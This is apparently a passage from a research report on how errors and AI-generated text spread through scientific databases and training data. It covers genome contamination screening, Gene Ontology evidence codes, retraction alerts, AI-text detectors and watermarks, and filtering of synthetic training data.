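A model's review of its own code is a poor substitute for the tests. If the model approved faulty programs at the same rate as correct ones, 60% of the approved programs would be correct, the same share as before. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) reports that compiling or running code agrees with actual correctness, while a model's review of its own work does not. Compiling is a weaker check than running the code, since a program can compile and still give the wrong answer.

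Selecting text because it looks plausible can be worse than choosing it at random. In one of Le's experiments, OPT-125m generated extra text and the next generation trained on only half of it. After ten generations, 5% of the rare words remained when Le kept the half that the model rated most likely, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half. Favouring rare words in the simpler model preserved more of them but made predictions worse, because the filter also kept the errors around them.

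A strong model's output can also be used to train a smaller model without checking every sentence. Models with fewer than 10 million weights learned to write coherent, simple English from the GPT-written children's stories. This is very different from training a model on its own output, because the small models gained new knowledge.

Even accurate checks can reduce variety. If a developer always keeps the highest-scoring answers, later models may concentrate on a few successful methods and lose the others. A developer can limit this by keeping several different correct solutions and continuing to train on human-written text.

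Facts about the world are harder to check than programs. Testing an enzyme's function requires a laboratory, and checking whether a paper supports a claim requires reading it. Developers can compare a model's statements with a reference database, but the database's errors, such as Google Scholar's entries for nonexistent papers, carry over into the check.

Somebody therefore has to keep finding things out independently, and Le argues that language models weaken the incentive to do so. In Le's theoretical model, a correct answer is worth 1, and the effort of finding it independently subtracts 0.3. People rely on the language model as long as that leaves them better off. As more of them do, fewer write new text, and the language model's accuracy falls until it reaches 70%, where asking it is no better than finding the answer independently. If people can instead check an answer, which subtracts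 0.05, and do their own research only when the answer is wrong, accuracy settles at about 93%. These figures assume that the effort is the same for everyone, and Le has not tested the predictions on real users.

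## Which provenance and curation measures have worked

Few measures against false records have before-and-after figures. The clearest figures come from genome databases, where software now removes DNA that belongs to the wrong organism. Evidence labels and retraction alerts have partial support. Most proposals for AI text and training data have not been tested to see whether they reduce false records.

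### Screening genomes for foreign DNA

Sequencing an animal's genome often picks up DNA from its gut bacteria and parasites, or from other samples in the laboratory. If this foreign DNA reaches GenBank, its genes appear under the animal's name, and annotation software can copy the mistake into new entries. The US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), which runs GenBank, built the program FCS-GX to find foreign DNA.

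*Rapid and sensitive detection of genome contamination at scale with FCS-GX* (Astashyn, Tvedte and colleagues, 2024) describes how the program FCS-GX finds contamination. It cuts a genome into pieces and compares each one with a reference collection of 709 billion bases, the letters of DNA. If a piece of a supposed bird genome matches a parasite much better than it matches birds, the program flags it. To detect relatives of the species in its collection, the program ignores every third base, which often varies without changing the protein, and treats chemically similar bases as the same.

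In April 2023 the team screened nearly 1.6 million genomes in GenBank and its partner archives and found 36.8 billion suspect bases. These were 0.16% of the total, but they included 2.9 million annotated proteins. Half of the contamination came from 161 genomes. The contaminated share had stayed about the same since 2017, so better sequencing technology had not solved the problem.

The team focused its cleaning on RefSeq, a smaller collection that NCBI selects from GenBank and can edit itself. It removed 548 million bases and 30,356 proteins from 124 genomes of animals, plants and other eukaryotes, and dropped 1,284 genomes of bacteria and archaea, another group of single-celled organisms. Contamination in RefSeq fell from its 2020 peak by 90% for eukaryotes and 53% for bacteria and archaea. FCS-GX accounts for only part of the drop, since NCBI had already removed 5,694 suspect genomes of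 bacteria and archaea by another method.

The team used FCS-GX both to clean the collection and to measure the result, so the figures leave out any contamination the program can't detect. In most tests on short fragments, FCS-GX found more than 95% of the foreign DNA if the reference collection included the species. Without the species, the median fell to between 17% and 63% for eukaryotes, depending on the group. The program wrongly flagged fewer than two in 10,000 sequences.

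Screening also requires a clean reference collection. An older program flagged 22,013 sequences in a mouse genome because they matched contaminated reference entries, including a supposed plant sequence that contained mouse DNA. The NCBI team therefore screened its own reference collection several times while building it.

GenBank is harder to clean because only the depositors can change or remove their entries. NCBI got 100 GenBank genomes cleaned and put a warning on 409 with more than 10 million contaminated bases. In May 2023, it began screening new submissions with FCS-GX, which stops errors before anyone can copy them.

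This success may not carry over to text. Bacterial DNA is recognisable even in the middle of a bird's genome, but a false sentence in an encyclopedia looks much like a true one, so checking it requires another source.

### Evidence labels

The Gene Ontology (GO) is a shared vocabulary for what genes do, and every annotation that uses it carries a code for the type of evidence. "IDA", for example, means a curator found a direct laboratory test in a published paper. "IEA" means software assigned the annotation. The Gene Ontology Consortium's *Guide to GO evidence codes* explains that nobody reviews IEA annotations one by one and that users generally can't trace them to an experiment.

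UniProt labels the individual statements in an entry by source. According to *Exploring protein glycosylation across GlyGen, UniProtKB, and related knowledgebases for data integration*, a user can trace each one to a publication, a rule for transferring annotations or the program that generated it.

*The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2023* advises against treating the evidence codes as a ranking, with experiments at the top and software at the bottom, though many users do. An experiment may show only when or where a gene is active, which suggests a function without proving it. Other experiments test many genes at once, and nobody reviews the results gene by gene. But experts carefully review many annotations that don't come directly from an experiment.

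Škunca, Altenhoff and Dessimoz (2012), in *Quality of Computationally Inferred Gene Ontology Annotations*, tested the reputation of software-assigned annotations. They took an old release of the database and looked up what had happened to its annotations three years later. New experiments had confirmed some and contradicted others, and curators had removed some without a new experiment. For each GO term, the team calculated

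reliability = confirmed / (confirmed + contradicted + removed)

Between 2006 and 2011, the reliability of electronic annotations rose steadily even as their number grew exponentially. For the 2008 release, it averaged 0.52, compared with 0.33 for annotations that curators had made without direct experimental evidence. The curated average was low mainly because one large batch of mouse annotations was removed. Without annotations of that type, it was 0.58, slightly higher than the electronic average.

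A reliability of 0.52 doesn't mean that 48% of the annotations were wrong, because the measure excludes unchanged annotations, which were uninformative, and counts every removal as a failure, even if the annotation was correct. It also covers only 12 well-studied organisms. The trend in reliability is more informative than the level and suggests that automatic annotation can improve as it expands.

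The team could not have measured this improvement without the labels, although the labels did not cause it. Annotations derived from enzyme numbers were much more reliable than those copied between related genes in different species, but both kinds were labelled with the same code, IEA. A separate column gave the method, but many users and programs ignored it. Škunca and colleagues recommended separate codes for different methods. EMBL-EBI now combines nine automatic pipelines and records the method behind each annotation, but this helps only people who look beyond the main code.

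Labels can do more when they control how annotations spread. For *A compendium of human gene functions derived from evolutionary modelling* (Feuermann, Mi and colleagues, 2025), experts examined family trees of related genes and marked the branches where a function probably arose or disappeared. The method assigns a function to a gene only if the gene descends from a branch that gained it and no later branch in that line of descent lost it. In one family, an ancestral enzyme handled sulphur, but several of its human descendants activate small proteins that tag other proteins. The experts marked the old function as lost on those branches, so the method did not assign it to those descendants.

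This approach addresses overprediction, the most common error in the enzyme databases. It produced 68,667 annotations covering 82% of human protein-coding genes, each traceable to at least one experiment. Of these, 43,206 were new for the human genes concerned, and the team estimated their reliability at 90% to 97%. The estimate does not come from laboratory checks of the new annotations, but it is far better than TrEMBL's error rates would suggest.

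A label has no effect if the next user discards it. The developers of ProtET, a protein-editing model, discarded the labels giving the source of each protein's name. Pop and colleagues say it is unclear whether developers routinely use evidence labels when they assemble training data. They praise InterPro, a database of protein families, for prominently marking summaries that a language model wrote. Readers are unlikely to miss these marks, but a program that extracts only the summary will leave them out.

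Expert review has limits too. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a language model wrote definitions for GO terms. Some were plausible but subtly wrong, and only the more expert curators noticed the errors. A label such as "reviewed by a person" may therefore mean little unless the person knows the subject well. GO has so far kept the newest AI predictions of gene function out of its database because they are not precise enough.

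### Getting corrections to the copies

Correcting an entry doesn't correct the copies already in other databases. Silveira, de Melo-Minardi and colleagues (2014), in *ENZYMAP*, give the example of a Nipah virus surface protein that closely resembles a family of viral enzymes but isn't an enzyme. Swiss-Prot listed it as one until 2008. The Protein Data Bank still did when the paper was written, years after researchers had determined the protein's structure. The paper also notes that corrections tend to spread slowly even within a single database.

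Curators need to know where the copies of a record are before they can send them a correction. Goudey and colleagues checked 123 million bacterial records in GenBank and found that 73% contained structured information about the source of their annotations. About 10% of those, or 9 million records, cited a source that a database had since removed or merged with another. Some of these sources had probably disappeared for harmless reasons, such as duplication, but nobody had updated the records that relied on them. The count also excludes records whose sources had changed without disappearing.

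Goudey and colleagues propose treating all the sequence databases as one network. Each record is a point, and links show which records supplied an annotation, which came from the same piece of DNA, and which have similar sequences. The network could help in two ways:

- **Finding errors.** A record that disagrees with its close neighbours is suspect. If six nearly identical proteins are listed under a worm and two under humans, the two human entries are probably wrong.
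- **Correcting copies.** Once a curator has confirmed an error, software can follow the copying links forward and flag every record that took its annotation from the wrong one.

The first method can fail if most of the neighbours are wrong, as in the enzyme class EC 1.1.3.15, where a correctly labelled protein could stand out. Comparing records with experimentally tested proteins avoids this problem. When Goudey and colleagues did so for 10.6 million bacterial enzymes, about 2 million were less than 35% identical to the nearest tested protein with the same function. They regard these as candidates for re-annotation, though many could be correct.

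The second method depends on links that often don't exist. Curators had corrected many of the early entries containing the misspelling "Putaitve", but in 2022 it still appeared in 83 GenBank records and 46 RefSeq records, even though it is easy to search for. An ordinary wrong label would be much harder to find. The network is a good plan and parts of it work, but nobody has yet shown that it reduces errors across several databases.

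Silveira and colleagues tried to spread corrections to other entries without any record of copying between them. Their program learned from 55,908 changes to enzyme numbers over 44 releases of Swiss-Prot, then predicted which other entries curators would change. Its predictions matched the curators' actual changes more closely than an older program's did. But some of those changes only reflected new numbering rules, so a predicted change doesn't necessarily indicate an error.

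Versioned records make corrections easier to follow. GO archives its releases and reports what changed in each. When it withdraws a term that has a replacement, it leaves a pointer to the new term. UniParc keeps links to the original records of proteins that have left UniProt's main database. These archives can't update copies held elsewhere, but they let users find out which version a dataset came from and what has changed since.

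### Retraction alerts

The Retraction Watch database is close to a shared correction feed for scientific publishing. Crossref acquired it and now offers it for free. It lists retracted papers and the reasons for each retraction. It also covers corrections, expressions of concern and reinstatements, according to *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026). Other databases can check their own references against it, and they need to because many of them mark retractions inconsistently, as *(Non-)retracted academic papers in OpenAlex* (2024) notes.

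Reactome, a database of the chemical reactions and pathways in cells, has used the Retraction Watch list to find and correct entries that relied on retracted papers. *The Reactome Knowledgebase 2026* reports that its staff checked 39,806 references against the list and found 62 retracted papers, 51 of which they judged unusable. They then reviewed the 90 reactions that relied on these papers, revising 66 and removing 18. They also revised 108 written descriptions.

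The check worked because Reactome records which papers support which reaction, so staff could go straight from a retraction to the affected entries. The small number of retracted papers also reflects an older policy of citing only a few authoritative papers and relying on two or more independent experts where possible, so a database with a looser policy would have more retracted papers to deal with.

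Wikipedia has been slow to correct citations to retracted papers. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,181 such citations in the English edition. Editors had added about half before the retraction. They added another 20% afterwards without telling readers that the paper had been retracted. These problem citations lasted a median of 3.7 years before an editor removed them or added a visible warning to the text.

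RetractionBot flags citations to retracted papers in Wikipedia reference lists, and editors fixed flagged citations faster than unflagged ones. This is good evidence that alerts help, but not proof, because Shi and colleagues did not assign the flags at random. A person must still do the hardest part, which is deciding whether the sentence is still true without its source. Editors were slower to fix citations to papers that researchers had cited heavily, perhaps because such papers seem authoritative.

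Retraction notices don't reliably reach language models through training. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open models on the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers, all retracted before October 2023. The models had no web access, but their training data ran to mid-2024 or later. They classified between 82% and 88% of the papers as not retracted. Even their correct answers often included the wrong reason.

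The models may have learned more about retractions than their answers showed. Many answers said only that the abstract didn't mention a retraction, so the models seem to have relied on the abstract instead of what they had learned in training. They almost never called a sound paper retracted, so they were not simply guessing. The models are also well behind the best current ones, but the result still suggests that publishing a correction alongside an error is a weak way to correct a model. A system that looks up each paper's status before answering should do better if its list of retractions is current.

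### Recognising AI text

The best commercial detectors have become quite accurate on long, unedited text. In a 2025 audit, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago found that Pangram, which Wiki Education uses, could keep false positives to 0.5% or less and still catch most AI text. Short passages were harder to classify. These results may not hold today, because models have changed since then and people can edit or paraphrase AI text.

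As with screening for fake references, false alarms can outnumber correct flags where AI text is rare. For example, a detector might catch 95% of AI-written articles and wrongly flag 0.5% of human-written ones. If 6% of 10,000 new articles are AI-written, it would flag 570 of those and 47 human-written articles, so about 92% of its flags would be correct. In an older collection of the same size where only 0.1% of articles are AI-written, it would flag about 10 AI-written articles and 50 human-written ones, so only about one flag in six would be correct.

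A more basic limitation is that detectors don't test whether a statement is true. A perfect detector would flag an accurate AI-written summary and pass the reference that Elsevier invented. Detectors are therefore best used to choose which entries to check first. Wiki Education uses them this way when it asks flagged writers for supporting quotations, so an honest writer who is wrongly flagged loses some time but can restore the text.

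A model's developer can build a watermark into the text it generates. As the model writes, software slightly favours some words over others in a secret pattern, and a program that has the pattern can check for it later. Google has added such a watermark, SynthID, to text from Gemini. Detection needs a reasonably long passage in which several words would do equally well, and a two-word protein name or a bibliographic reference leaves almost no choice of words. Rewriting or translating the text weakens the watermark, and anyone running an open model can leave it out.

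Content credentials are signed records of how someone made or edited a file. They suit photographs better than plain text, because copying a paragraph into a web form normally leaves the record behind. For databases, it is more practical to require depositors to name the program that produced an entry and to store that name in a separate field. This label relies on depositors' honesty, but it works for short entries and survives as long as users keep the field. No one has yet shown that any of these methods reduces the number of false records in a database.

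### Labels and filters in training data

Developers can also label training text with its source. Tianyu Gao and colleagues at Princeton University put the name of each page's website, such as "en.wikipedia.org", before its text. In 2025 they reported that a model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way performed as well as one trained normally on 50% more text. They left the names out during the last part of training so that the model would also work without them.

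Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li tested the idea more directly in 2024 with invented biographies. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, a model stored as little as a twentieth of the useful facts it could otherwise have learned. Putting a marker before each useful passage recovered much of the loss, even though nobody told the model what the marker meant. But the junk consisted of facts too rare to be worth learning, and it did not contradict the useful ones. Neither experiment shows that a source label would stop a model from learning a false entry in a usually reliable source.

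Developers more commonly filter synthetic data, often by the confidence of the model that produced it. *Deep Prior Framework*, a 2026 paper on predicting protein functions, describes labels for about 38.6 million unreviewed UniProt proteins and suggests using the labels to train better models. The team accepted only labels with a confidence score of at least 0.999. On its test set, that cutoff gave an average precision of 95.6%, so about one label in 23 was wrong.

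At that rate, even one label per protein would add about 1.7 million errors to the training data. The true number could be higher, because unreviewed proteins may be harder to label than those in the test set. A score of 0.999 doesn't mean a label is 99.9% likely to be correct, but a strict cutoff is still much better than none.

Developers can also check a model's answers against a curated database during training. Aleksander and colleagues describe rBio, a Chan Zuckerberg Initiative biology model that gets a higher reward when its answers agree with GO. This makes GO's decision to keep out unreviewed AI predictions more important, because a model could otherwise be rewarded for agreeing with another model's mistakes.

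Developers can avoid most AI text by using archives from before ChatGPT's release in late November 2022, but these archives go out of date. For example, GO's release of early November 2022 had about 997,000 annotations with experimental support. By July 2025, GO had 1.135 million and had withdrawn 4,173 terms from its vocabulary. A developer who stayed with the old release would miss the new findings and keep training models on the withdrawn terms.

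Text archived before ChatGPT also contains errors, including the mislabelled enzymes, the misread phrase about electron microscopy and many phantom references. A sensible compromise is to train models mostly on older text for general language and on curated sources for recent facts, but no published comparison shows how much this reduces false statements.

Outsiders can rarely tell which of these precautions a developer has taken. The European Union's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Developers have until August 2027 to do this for models released before August 2025. In the official template, they name large public datasets, list the websites that supplied the most text and describe any synthetic data. A summary could show that a developer used Wikipedia or PubMed Central, but not which articles or versions, so it could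 not establish that a model was trained on a particular false entry.

### Who pays for checking

Automatic screening is fast enough to cover entire databases. Astashyn and colleagues screened 28,774 eukaryote genomes in 18 days on a single server. Bacterial and archaeal genomes took about two seconds each, so screening all 1.5 million would take about five weeks. Comparing a list of references with the Retraction Watch database also takes little effort, although Reactome's staff still had to read the affected entries.

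Expert review can't expand in the same way. GO's curators added findings from about 15,000 papers over three years, and no plausible budget would let people examine all of UniProt's unreviewed proteins. Experts can cover many more entries by reviewing models that each apply to a whole family of genes. Feuermann and colleagues built models for 6,333 gene families that cover more than 17,000 human genes. The models also supply annotations for other species, but the benefit depends on how much biologists already know. These annotations reach 78% of genes in the average vertebrate but only 49% in bacteria.

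UniProt's recent cuts to its main database should also make annotation more manageable, but Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder point out that the cuts are uneven. By their count, UniProt planned to keep 62.5% of eukaryotic entries, 22.6% of archaeal entries and 12.5% of viral entries. Having fewer near-duplicates may mean fewer copies of each error, but nobody has measured whether the share of wrong labels has fallen, and the errors in the removed entries are still in the archive.

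The people who benefit from checking mostly don't contribute to it. A depositor saves time by accepting an automatic label, and a developer can download the whole database for free, while curators and volunteers deal with the mistakes. Pop and colleagues call for more funding for public databases. Companies that train models on these databases could help fund them, as some already help fund Wikipedia by buying access to its data through Wikimedia Enterprise. Charging for the data itself would be riskier, because many researchers who find and report errors rely on free access.
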